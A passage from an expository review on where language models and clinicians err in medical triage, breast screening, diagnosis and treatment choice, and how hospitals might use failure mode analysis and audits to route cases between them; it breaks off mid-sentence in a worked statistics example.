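Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the cause inside three small open models. A simple classifier could use a model's internal activity, recorded while the model processed the case, to tell almost perfectly whether the patient needed emergency care. The signal was weaker when the model chose its answer letter. So a model can encode that a patient needs emergency care and still give the wrong recommendation.

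Newer models still under-triage some patients. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of Xiao and colleagues' 50 high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tested later models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 900 synthetic patients. The six highest-scoring models missed 1.9% to 2.5% of serious cases and raised false alarms on 27% to 29% of benign ones. GPT-5.2 missed 2.0% and raised false alarms on 40%. On this test, false alarms have become less common since GPT-5.2, but the best models still miss about as many serious cases.

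The true miss rates are probably higher for complicated patients. Cortico, which makes clinical software, excluded cases without a clear answer. In an audit, 27% of answers to such cases were unsafe by its reference standard, compared with 15% for the cases it kept. AI reviewers wrote that standard, and some of them were models in the ranking.

Small, older models do much worse. Llama 3.1 8B missed 49% of Cortico's serious cases. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test based on Nigerian primary care, the same model told 77 of 100 emergency patients to seek care that day instead of immediately. A looser score that counted any referral as correct would have recorded no misses.

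### Misjudged probability or misplaced threshold

A model that tells an emergency patient to wait may have underestimated the danger, or it may have estimated the danger correctly but required too high a probability before recommending emergency care. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated these two faults in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases.

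Let p be the probability that the patient needs emergency care, M the cost of missing an emergency and U the cost of an unnecessary referral. Waiting has an expected cost of p·M, and referring has an expected cost of (1 − p)·U. Referral is therefore the better choice when

p > U / (U + M)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referring a patient is a 1/11 chance of an emergency, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A model that estimates a 2% chance for a patient in real danger has misjudged the probability. If it estimates 40% and still advises waiting, its threshold is too high, at least for anyone who thinks missing an emergency is the worse error.

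The researchers asked each model for the probability in one conversation and for a yes-or-no decision in another. They used both sets of answers to work out what relative weight on a wrong yes and a wrong no best explained the model's decisions. They then asked for decisions again, this time stating how much worse one error was than the other, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning.

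In the main analysis of 576 cases, the four central models were good at ranking patients by risk. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, they assigned the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. Their decisions differed much more. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of other patients unnecessarily.

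Which of these is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary referral. With 64 emergencies and 512 other patients, ChatGPT Health's rates would produce 33 misses and about 51 unnecessary referrals. A model at the worse end of both of the other ranges would produce about 4 misses and 143 unnecessary referrals. If the two errors are equally bad, ChatGPT Health does better, with 84 errors to the other model's 147. If a miss is ten times as bad, ChatGPT Health does much worse, with a weighted total of 381 to the other model's 183.

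When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They used GPT-5-mini, the model ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on, because the version of ChatGPT Health in the original study is no longer available.

The AI's expected loss, g(x) in the routing inequality, depends on the model's instructions as well as the model itself. If a test shows that a model ranks patients well but refers too few, the hospital can state its priorities in the instructions and measure again before it sends those cases to clinicians. Only errors that remain at the chosen trade-off are a reason to route. The false alarms in Cortico's test might also come partly from a misplaced threshold, since its prompt stated no trade-off.

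But a misplaced threshold doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies. At the same low false-alarm rate, a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more of them. Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have applied any single trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms consistently.

Most models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gives every emergency a probability between 12% and 30%, and every other case less than 8%. It ranks the cases perfectly. But if a hospital considers a miss five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the cut-off for referral is 1/6, or about 17%, and the model will miss every emergency it scores below that. Yamin and colleagues propose that hospitals choose the cut-off by checking the model's probabilities against a sample of their own reviewed cases. In this example, a cut-off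 of 10% would produce no errors. The method fails if the ranking is wrong, and the hospital would have to repeat it if the model or the patients changed.

GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs closely, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to them when reasoning was off or set to the minimum. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but less than instructed.

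The evidence covers few distinct patients, because the 576 cases are versions of only 18 scenarios and the 64 emergencies are the same asthma attack and ketoacidosis as before. A larger analysis of 1,248 cases covered 39 scenarios and counted borderline cases as emergencies. The models ranked patients less well in that analysis, putting 86% to 94% of pairs in the right order. Stating the trade-off still led GPT-5-mini to catch roughly 30% more of the emergencies, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

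### Irrelevant details and first impressions

Changing a detail that shouldn't matter sometimes changes the advice. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted in 13% of responses when the case included reassurance from family or friends, compared with 3% when it didn't. Most of the shifted answers were still acceptable. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but their data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

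The results were more worrying for a case in which a patient reported suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions of the case that gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal test results.

Newer models remain sensitive to such details. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their 100 cases by changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model's score fell, but the scores of the clinical tools fell less than those of the general models.

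Models can also fixate on the first thing a patient mentions. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient in an emergency department. The models rated urgency at five points in each conversation. Their ratings got no better after the first four turns, which covered the patient's main complaint. Removing those turns changed the results, but removing later ones made almost no difference.

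The later turns did contain useful information. On 50 of the conversations, three clinicians who could choose when to decide scored about 0.9 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best model scored 0.295. The models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked, so they seem to have found the information but failed to use it. Turning on their reasoning modes didn't solve the problem. Srirag and colleagues did not test GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, so the weakness may be smaller now.

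Mass General Brigham reported a related failure in 21 models that were given 29 published cases in stages. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but each failed to produce an adequate list of alternative diagnoses more than 80% of the time. A model that names the right disease once all the results are in may therefore be a poor guide to which tests to order.

### Standard treatment for unusual patients

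Researchers usually compare a model's cancer treatment advice with that of a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a plan. In *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, Liu, Wang and He (2026) reviewed 29 publications and concluded that AI often follows guidelines but ignores contraindications, the reasons a treatment would be unsafe for a particular patient.

In a study of 179 patients with stage II colon cancer, ChatGPT-5 chose the same treatment as the tumor board for 70% of them. Where the two differed, it tended to recommend more treatment. Agreement was lower for patients who were 70 or older, were in poor general condition, or had several risk factors. A hospital knows these characteristics in advance, so it could use them in a rule for routing cases.

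The evidence that the model ignored contraindications is weaker than the conclusion implies. Liu and colleagues also report that the model's tendency to recommend extra treatment was strongest in younger, healthier patients, who have the fewest contraindications. In some studies, the board relied on facts that the researchers had not given the AI, such as earlier side effects. A fuller case summary might fix that without changing who decides. As the review acknowledges, a tumour board can also be wrong, so disagreeing with it isn't necessarily an error.

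In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a patient with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a cautious second attempt, while the newer GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose. Models may be improving, but a single case can't show that newer ones handle contraindications better in general.

### Features of the case and checks on the answer

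Few of these failures come with a feature that a hospital could use to route the case before the model answers.

| Failure | Visible in the incoming case | Possible check on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage of a worsening asthma attack | Known asthma, wheezing and repeated inhaler use | Confirm the urgency |
| Shift caused by reassurance from family | The reassurance itself | Ask again without it |
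| Unsuitable cancer treatment | Age, general condition and other illnesses | Compare the plan with the patient's contraindications |
| Fixation on the main complaint | Nothing specific, since every patient has one | Check whether the advice reflects later information |
| Omitted action | Nothing specific | Compare the answer with a checklist |
| Invented finding or reference | Nothing specific | Compare the answer with the record or source |

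In *IMCBench* (2026), all eight models tended to give less safe advice about images of malignant lesions than benign ones. Routing only the malignant lesions to a clinician would require knowing which ones are malignant, which is what the patients are asking.

The rule can be simple when a case has a visible feature. For example, a service could have a person handle every message that mentions suicidal thoughts, without having to predict when the helpline banner will fail. A rule for asthma is less reliable, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave very different results on the same prompts.

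A model's answers need to be checked for omissions and invented facts. A clinician could do this, but wrong advice from a model can mislead doctors, and reading every answer would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Software could do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues found that having a different company's model review an answer, rather than having a model review its own, added 2.6 percentage points to a score that rewards complete and appropriate advice. The gain depended on using a strong model as the final reviewer.

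## Comparisons on the same patients: whether clinicians and AI fail in different places

Record reviews show where clinicians go wrong, and validation studies and test cases show where AI does, but usually on different patients. Comparing those findings can't show whether the AI would have caught a clinician's mistake, or the reverse. To find out, researchers have clinicians and the AI judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers, then check both answers against one reference standard. In each case, either both are right, only the clinician is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. Having the AI handle a case instead of the clinician, or the reverse, changes whether the answer is right only if exactly one of them is right.

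### Measuring overlap in breast screening

*Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) describes a Dutch study, led by Suzanne van Winkel, in which researchers ran the AI program Transpara on 42,236 screening mammograms that radiologists had already read. One radiologist found 46.9% of the cancers, the program found 48.6%, and the two together found 60.2%. These figures are enough to calculate the share of cancers found by both, only by the radiologist, only by the program, and by neither.

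"Together" may mean that the radiologist, the program or both flagged the woman, which would fit the drop in specificity from nearly 98% for each alone to 95.8% for the pair. If so, of every 1,000 cancers, the radiologist flagged 469, the program flagged 486, and at least one of them flagged 602, so both flagged 469 + 486 − 602 = 353.

| | AI flagged | AI missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist flagged | 353 | 116 | 469 |
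| Radiologist missed | 133 | 398 | 531 |
| Total | 486 | 514 | 1,000 |

These cells give the error overlap:

overlap = (both wrong × all cases) / (clinician wrong × AI wrong) = (398 × 1,000) / (531 × 514) = 1.46

The radiologist and the program both missed the same cancer about one and a half times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, but each also caught more than 100 cancers that the other missed.

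The miss rates are high because the study counted cancers found between screenings or later. Some would have been invisible to any reader, but excluding them would change the overlap less than one might expect, because both miss rates would also fall. If 200 of the 398 were invisible, the overlap would be 1.52. Follow-up is a bigger concern, because a flag from the program alone did not lead to a biopsy, so a cancer that only the program flagged counts only if it surfaced later. The researchers think longer follow-up might show that some of the program's apparent false alarms were real cancers, which would lower the overlap.

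By the same subtraction, out of 1,000 women without cancer, the radiologist wrongly flagged about 23 and the program about 22, but only about 3 women were flagged by both. Recalling every woman flagged by either would therefore cause nearly twice as many false alarms as relying on one alone.

Adding the program raised the share of cancers found more than adding a second radiologist did, partly because of a looser rule for recalling women. A second radiologist raised the share only to 51.7%, perhaps because two radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. But the two radiologists settled their disagreements by consensus and raised no more false alarms than one radiologist alone. The second may also have known the first's result.

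### What 26 cancers can show

*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined which kinds of cancer radiologists and AI disagree on. It used 1,829 examinations from six European institutions, of which 421 showed cancer. For earlier research, 39 breast radiologists had produced 9,843 readings, or about five per examination. The team ran Lunit's Insight MMG on the same examinations and counted a score of 10% or more as a recall.

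A cancer counted as AI-missed if the AI scored it below 10% and at least one radiologist had flagged it, and as human-missed if the AI scored it 10% or higher and at least one radiologist had cleared it. The researchers found 34 such cancers and dropped eight because files were corrupted or it was unclear which breast held the tumour. That left 15 AI-missed and 11 human-missed cancers. Fourteen radiologists then described all 26 without knowing whether the AI or a radiologist had missed each one.

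| | AI-missed | Human-missed |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm |
| Readings that gave calcifications as the type of lesion | 18% | 27% |
| Readings that rated the lesion very visible | 17% | 26% |
| Readings that rated cancer very likely | 20% | 33% |

The size difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0014), but the difference in calcifications was not (p = 0.396). A calcification gap at least this large would appear about 40% of the time if no real difference existed. The fourteen radiologists also agreed poorly about what they saw. Their agreement on how likely the human-missed lesions were to be cancer was 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

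van Winkel and colleagues suggest that radiologists tended to overlook suspicious areas or dismiss their calcifications as harmless, whereas the program tended to score small lesions too low. If so, lowering the program's threshold might recover some of its misses without sending anyone to a different reader, at the cost of more false alarms.

Even the size result is uncertain. Ten of the 11 human-missed cancers came from one centre, in Padua, so the pattern may reflect its patients or its radiologists. One radiologist measured the lesions at the spot that most readers had marked, without confirmation that the cancer was there. The count of 11 is also surprisingly low. Several readers assessed each of the 421 cancers, and a miss by any one of them was enough for a cancer to count as human-missed, so there should have been far more. The researchers may have applied a stricter rule than the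 one they described.

The 26 cancers show that both kinds of disagreement occur, and they give larger studies a pattern to test. They can't show how common either kind is. They also can't be used to calculate overlap, because the researchers left out every cancer that both sides found or both missed.

Other studies give the size pattern mixed support. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the 15 cancers that at least one first reader missed averaged 16.2 mm, and the eight that the AI missed averaged 10.4 mm. But in the Dutch study, only 16.6% of the cancers diagnosed later that AI had caught and radiologists had missed were larger than 20 mm, although the tumour data were incomplete.

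Unlike tumour size, breast density could be used in a routing rule, but the same-case evidence gives some reason to doubt a rule that sends cases with dense breasts to radiologists. In the double-reading cohort, three of the 15 cancers in dense breasts were missed by at least one first reader, and the AI missed none. Of the 80 cancers in less dense breasts, 12 were missed by at least one first reader and 8 by the AI. Van Winkel and colleagues also thought that density might hinder AI slightly less than it hinders radiologists. The numbers are far too small to be conclusive, and counting a miss by any one of several readers makes the humans look worse. Still, the Korean finding that AI misses cancers in dense breasts doesn't show that radiologists do better there.

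### Mammograms taken before an interval cancer

Interval cancers provide more examples of possible human misses. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) covers 184,935 screening mammograms from one American academic centre, where 148 women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a negative result. At least three radiologists reviewed each of these women's mammograms to work out why the result had been negative.

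| Why the screening was negative | Share of the 148 | Flagged by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slight signs that warranted action | 26% | 89% |
| Cancer that mammography could not show | 24% | under 72% |
| Slight signs that did not warrant action | 22% | 72% |
| Reading error | 17% | 90% |
| Cancer that appeared after the screening | 6% | under 72% |
| Technical error | 5% | under 72% |

The AI scored 131 of the mammograms from 1 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counted as a flag. It flagged 90% of the mammograms with a reading error, but reading errors explained only about 25 of the 148 cancers. It was worse at locating the cancer, marking the right place in only 35% to 68% of cases among the types visible at screening. A radiologist directed to the wrong place may well dismiss the warning. The flag is also useful only if few healthy women score 8 or more.

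RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* describes a stricter test on tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Manisha Bahl and colleagues credited a Lunit program only if it marked the exact site of the cancer. It did so for 73 of 224 interval cancers, or 33%.

Interval cancers alone aren't enough to measure how much radiologists' and AI's errors overlap. Radiologists had cleared all of these mammograms, so the sample contains no cancers that they caught. A program that finds a third of interval cancers might catch all the cancers radiologists catch or miss half of them.

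Bahl's team also ran the program on 334 cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, and it failed to locate 16% of them. It missed 67% of the cancers that radiologists had missed, so many cancers are hard for both. The overlap figure depends on the share of all cancers that radiologists miss. It is 3.2 if they miss 10% and 2.6 if they miss 20%. Cancers that were invisible at screening explain only part of this overlap. If they made up 30% of the interval cancers, as in the 148-cancer study, the program would still have missed about half of the visible ones.

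The Korean study of AI-missed cancers has the opposite limitation, because it starts from the program's failures. RSNA reported that radiologists had also missed about a third of those 154 cancers. They had caught the other hundred or so, about 9% of the study's 1,097 cancers. If the two sets of errors were independent, radiologists would have missed about a third of all the cancers too. If they missed a smaller share, the errors overlapped more than chance predicts.

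All these studies look back at old images, so they assume that someone would have acted on the AI's warning. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* tested that assumption in a screening service, which gave cases flagged by the AI an extra review after two radiologists had read them. The extra reviews led to 70 more women being recalled and 24 more cancers being found, an increase of 7%, so AI can catch cancers that two radiologists miss. The AI probably flagged more than 24 such cancers, since any that the reviewers wrongly dismissed would have gone undiscovered.

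### Physicians and language models on the same cases

AI's lead is much larger in general diagnosis. In October 2026, Science published a comparison of general physicians with MAI-DxO, a system that Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented the same day. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described the method a year earlier. It used 304 puzzling cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The physician or the AI started with two or three sentences about the patient and could then ask questions and order tests. A separate language model held the case file and released only what they asked for, inventing a plausible result if the published case did not include the test. Another model graded the final diagnosis and accepted it if any error would have made little difference to the patient's care.

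MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that it solved 83% of the hard cases. Physicians solved 36% with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

Totals like these limit the number of cases that only physicians solved, but they don't reveal it:

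| | Very hard cases | Typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83% | 80% |
| Physician right | 36% | 47% |
| Only the physician right, if errors are independent | 6% | 9% |
| Only the physician right, at most | 17% | 20% |

In both sets, the true figure could be as low as zero. The figure would probably be different for specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases and whom Microsoft didn't test. The AI's score may also be partly due to memorization, because newer models could have been trained on the published cases. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases partly to check for this. A planned study in Boston could fill in the cells for real patients. According to Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, the study will take place in emergency waiting rooms. EconoTimes adds that physicians will assess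 the same patients independently.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did report cases that only physicians solved. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform on which physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each either a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses per case. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was absent from 34% to 54% of its lists. An individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those missed cases. The published ranges fit together to give these approximate cells:

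| | Model with fewest misses | Model with most misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both named the diagnosis | 41% | 31% |
| Only the physician did | 10% | 20% |
| Only the model did | 25% | 15% |
| Neither did | 24% | 34% |
| Error overlap | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The models had an advantage because they always listed five diagnoses, while a physician could stop at one. Even so, when a model's list left out the correct diagnosis, a physician had ranked it first 20% to 26% of the time.

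Zöller and colleagues then pooled the answers. They divided each contributor's weight by the rank the contributor gave a diagnosis, then added up the results for each diagnosis. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 and a physician 0.7. If the model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and the physician lists only the clot, pneumonia scores 1 and the clot scores 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, so the clot comes first. If the model hadn't listed the clot, the clot would score 0.7 and come second.

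Adding a physician improved the results of every model, and even of all five combined. This held in cardiology, gastroenterology, lung medicine, neurology and infectious disease. Adding the best model to a group of physicians also helped more than adding another physician. However, pooling saves physicians no time, because at least one physician has to work through each case. When only the physician has the right answer, pooling may rank that answer below the model's wrong one, and someone still has to choose between them.

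### Choosing a treatment

It is harder to tell whether clinicians and AI err differently when choosing treatments, because many studies use the clinicians' own decision as the reference standard. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes a study in which GPT-4o fully agreed with a tumour board in 56.1% of cases. GPT-4o did worse on complex cases such as metastatic prostate cancer, where it misjudged the extent of disease or put treatments in the wrong order. When the board's decision is treated as correct, no case can count as one that only the AI got right or that both got wrong. The IGUANA study of bowel pathology has the same problem, because it treated the pathologist's diagnosis as correct.

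In another test from the same review, OpenAI's o3 gave the right final diagnosis for 48.2% of images from inside the bladder, but it was right about whether to take a biopsy for 73.5%. This suggests that patterns of error in diagnosis may not carry over to decisions. Several diagnoses can lead to the same action, so a doctor and a model may agree on what to do even when they disagree about the disease.

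Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) covers a study by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, who found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at both diagnosis and managing care. This finding compares overall performance, and a model can outperform doctors on both tasks while making quite different mistakes on each.

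### How the clinician's share shrinks

The evidence that clinicians and AI make different errors is strongest in breast screening. Radiologists and AI each catch cancers that the other misses, and use in a working screening service has confirmed that AI finds some additional cancers. But the evidence on which features distinguish those cancers comes from a few dozen women. For general diagnosis, Zöller and colleagues studied far more cases across several specialties, but the models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024. Pathology and treatment choice lack a comparable count of how often both the clinician and the AI were right, only the clinician was, only the AI was, or neither was.

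As AI improves, fewer cases remain that only clinicians get right, because that share cannot exceed the AI's error rate. In Nori and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the journal cases and o3 solved 78.6%. If physicians solve 36% and errors are independent, the share that only a physician solves falls from 18% with GPT-4o to 8% with o3, and to 6% with MAI-DxO at 83% accuracy. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) attributes much of the rise in MAI-DxO's accuracy to stronger underlying models, so further progress in general-purpose models would probably reduce the physician-only share again.

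The share of cases that only a physician solves can also shrink faster than the AI's error rate. Between the weakest and strongest of Zöller and colleagues' models, the miss rate fell by about a third, from 54% to 34%, while the share that only a physician solved fell by half. Physicians missed a larger proportion of the diagnoses that the strongest model missed than of those that the weakest model missed.

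This makes the remaining human advantage harder to describe. If 1% of cases are ones that only physicians solve, a study of 304 cases would contain about three of them, far too few to show what those patients have in common.

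## Structured risk analysis: writing the catalogue and the routing rules

A hospital that wants to route cases has to start from whatever evidence of error it can find, perhaps a dozen missed cancers, some incident reports and one validation study. Engineers turn such evidence into a ranked list of failures through failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team works out how a process could fail and which failures need attention first. The method began in military and industrial work, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s.

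### From a flowchart to a list of failures

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, set out the usual steps:

1. Choose a process, normally a high-risk one.
2. Assemble a team from several professions.
3. Draw the process as a flowchart and list what could go wrong at each point, with causes and effects.
4. Score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and detectability, then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number".
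5. Recommend changes and decide how to measure whether they work.

For a bowel biopsy service, the flowchart would run from the request form to the pathologist's report. The list of failures might include a pathologist calling high-grade dysplasia low-grade. This error would score high for detectability, meaning that staff are unlikely to notice it, because the pathologists in Azam and colleagues' study seem to have been fully confident when they made it.

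A team that works from memory will leave things out. Shebl and colleagues had two teams at English teaching hospitals analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine involved kinds of failure the teams hadn't listed. Seven of those nine were missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. The teams also rated failures as more severe and more frequent than did the staff who reported similar incidents. It is therefore safer to begin the list with recorded errors and use the team's experience to fill the gaps.

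### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) builds FMEA into a five-step procedure for AI tools. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tries the procedure on a program for detecting hip fractures on X-rays. Lauren Oakden-Rayner co-wrote both papers.

1. Scoping. The auditors write down what the tool is for and how it should improve care. The hip program was meant to get patients to surgery sooner and spare them extra scans.
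2. Mapping. They trace the path of the patient and the data, then score the risks. For the hip program, Oakden-Rayner scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4 and left out detectability because staff would have struggled to notice most of the failures, so the scores would hardly have differed.
3. Collecting artifacts. They gather test data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, a way to run new cases through the tool. A description of the training data is often enough, since it shows which patients were scarce.
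4. Testing. They look through the errors for a pattern, compare subgroups, and try altered or difficult inputs.
5. Reflection. They choose remedies and decide whether the tool can stay in use. A hospital can also agree in advance on a minimum performance below which it will withdraw the tool.

The hip program made 10 errors on 400 X-rays, 200 of which showed fractures, and had higher sensitivity and specificity than every doctor in the comparison. But a radiologist who reviewed the errors found abnormal bones disproportionately often. The team went back through the X-rays and found six with severe deformities or signs of Paget's disease, a disorder that distorts bone. The program was wrong on 3 of those 6, compared with 7 of the other 394.

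Liu and colleagues point out that, apart from a few programmes such as British breast screening, nobody routinely measures clinicians' accuracy at a specific task. A catalogue's entries on clinicians will therefore usually rest on older and more limited evidence than its entries on AI.

### What is wrong with multiplying scores

Shebl and colleagues object that the risk priority number has no fixed meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability has a product of 192, and so does one that scores 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point increases the first product to 256 and the second to 216.

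The hip audit's frequency scale shows how scores can understate large differences in how often failures happen. A 4 meant several times a day, and a 1 meant at most once in six months. A failure that occurs three times a day occurs about 540 times in six months, but its frequency score is only four times that of a failure that occurs once.

The usual reply is that the number only determines which failures to address first. Liu and colleagues say it doesn't measure safety, and they warn against using it to set a threshold for acceptable risk. Many teams use thresholds anyway. The radiotherapy department in *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* treats anything above 250 as high risk, based on its own experience. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* uses a cut-off of 100, partly to keep the number of failures manageable.

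Even the order in which a team works on failures can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose failure A scores 3 for severity and 2 for frequency, and failure B scores 2 and 4. Multiplying the scores puts B first, by 8 to 6. If the team had numbered the four severity levels 1, 2, 5 and 10 instead of 1 to 4, A would come first, by 10 to 8. The car industry has adopted a method that gives priority to severity, and *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* applies it to cancer treatment.

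For routing, the score can at most suggest which failures to measure first. Comparing w·g(x) with f(x) + c requires error rates and the harm each error does, which a ranking cannot provide.

### Two sample entries

A usable catalogue entry records where the failure happens, how to recognise the cases, and how both decision-makers perform on them. Two example entries follow. The hip entry uses the audit's real figures. The polyp entry is invented, although the pathologists' error rate is modelled on Azam and colleagues' figures for serrated polyps.

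| Field | Clinician entry (illustration) | AI entry (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Polyps from bowel cancer screening, standard stain | Hip X-rays of adults in an emergency department, no metal implants |
| Routing feature | "Screening" and "polyp" on the request form | Paget's disease in the notes, or a deformity the radiographer can see |
| Error direction | Precancerous polyp called harmless (20), or the reverse (10) | Missed fracture (2), false alarm (1) |
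| Error rate (95% interval) | 30 of 250, or 12% (9% to 17%) | 3 of 6, or 50% (12% to 88%) |
| Harm | Missed follow-up, or needless colonoscopies | Delayed surgery, or needless admission |
| Other decision-maker, same cases | AI: 12 of 250, or 5% (3% to 8%) | Radiologists: not yet counted |
| Source | Invented comparison | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues |
| Software version | Invented tool, version 2.1 | 2022 study model, threshold 0.62 |
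| Review date | In 12 months, or at the next update if sooner | Before clinical use |

The interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. It stops a reader from treating 3 out of 6 like 300 out of 600.

### Turning the entries into rules

An entry justifies a routing rule only if it meets the four conditions set out earlier:

| Condition | Screening polyps | Abnormal hips |
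|---|---|---|
| Error rate differs from that elsewhere | Yes | Probably |
| Other decision-maker does better | Yes | Unknown |
| Staff can recognise the cases beforehand | Yes | Often |
| Switching changes an action that matters | Yes, follow-up | Yes, surgery |

The polyp entry meets all four, but the hospital still has to choose between using the AI alone and showing its output to a pathologist. Suppose both were wrong on 3 of the 250 polyps, only the pathologist on 27 and only the AI on 9. The AI alone would make 12 errors. Alternatively, a pathologist could record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and a second pathologist could settle the 36 disagreements. If the second pathologist is right in a share q of them, the total is

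3 + 36 × (1 − q)

This beats the AI alone only if q is above 75%. At 90%, the total is about 7 errors, so the hospital would avoid five, but pathologists would have to do 286 readings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else they could do with the time.

The hip entry can't yet support a permanent rule, because radiologists may also do badly on deformed hips. Five radiologists read the same six films for the study, so counting their errors would be a first step. In the meantime, a hospital could have a doctor read films of deformed hips as a precaution, which would add little work if they are rare. Liu and colleagues recommended further monitoring, and excluding deformed hips from the program's intended use if the failure is confirmed. They also warned that diverting a group of patients can create a two-tier service. For example, a patient with Paget's disease who arrives at night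 might wait hours for a radiologist while others get an immediate answer.

### When routing is the wrong remedy

The hip program ranked subtle fractures less well than radiologists did. This was true of no other type of fracture, though the test included only nine subtle ones. The hospital can't recognise groups like this in advance, but it can check the program's output against other facts about the patient. For example, if the program finds no fracture but the patient can't put weight on the leg, a doctor should look at the film.

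If both the clinician and the AI tend to fail on a type of case, the remedy depends on whether the image contains the information needed for a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite evidence that up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture need more imaging after an inconclusive X-ray, and that about a third of those have a fracture. A second radiologist can't see a fracture that the X-ray doesn't show, so these patients need a CT or MRI scan. When the image does contain the information but is hard to interpret, as with serrated polyps, a second specialist is more likely to help.

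Some failures come from the software's settings. The hip program caught 95.5% of fractures in the Australian test, but only 75% of 40 fractures from Stanford. It still generally scored Stanford films with fractures higher than those without, so the main problem was the threshold for calling a fracture. Lowering that threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to about 97%, while specificity fell from 100% to 88%. A routing rule would not have helped, because the failure affected the hospital's patients in general. The researchers chose the new threshold on the same 81 films they used to measure its performance, so it would need testing on other films.

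Retraining is preferable when staff can't identify the affected patients, or when those patients most need the tool, such as people with an untreated pneumothorax. The developer can add examples of the difficult cases or give existing ones more weight. But substantial changes may need a regulator's approval, and the hospital must then recheck every entry for that tool.

### How much evidence an entry needs

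Suppose an AI tool misses 8 of 40 cancers in dense breasts, and radiologists miss 4 of 40 in a separate sample. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 40 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 40) = 0.079

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −6 to +26 points. The AI could be much worse than the radiologists or slightly better. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, each sample would need about

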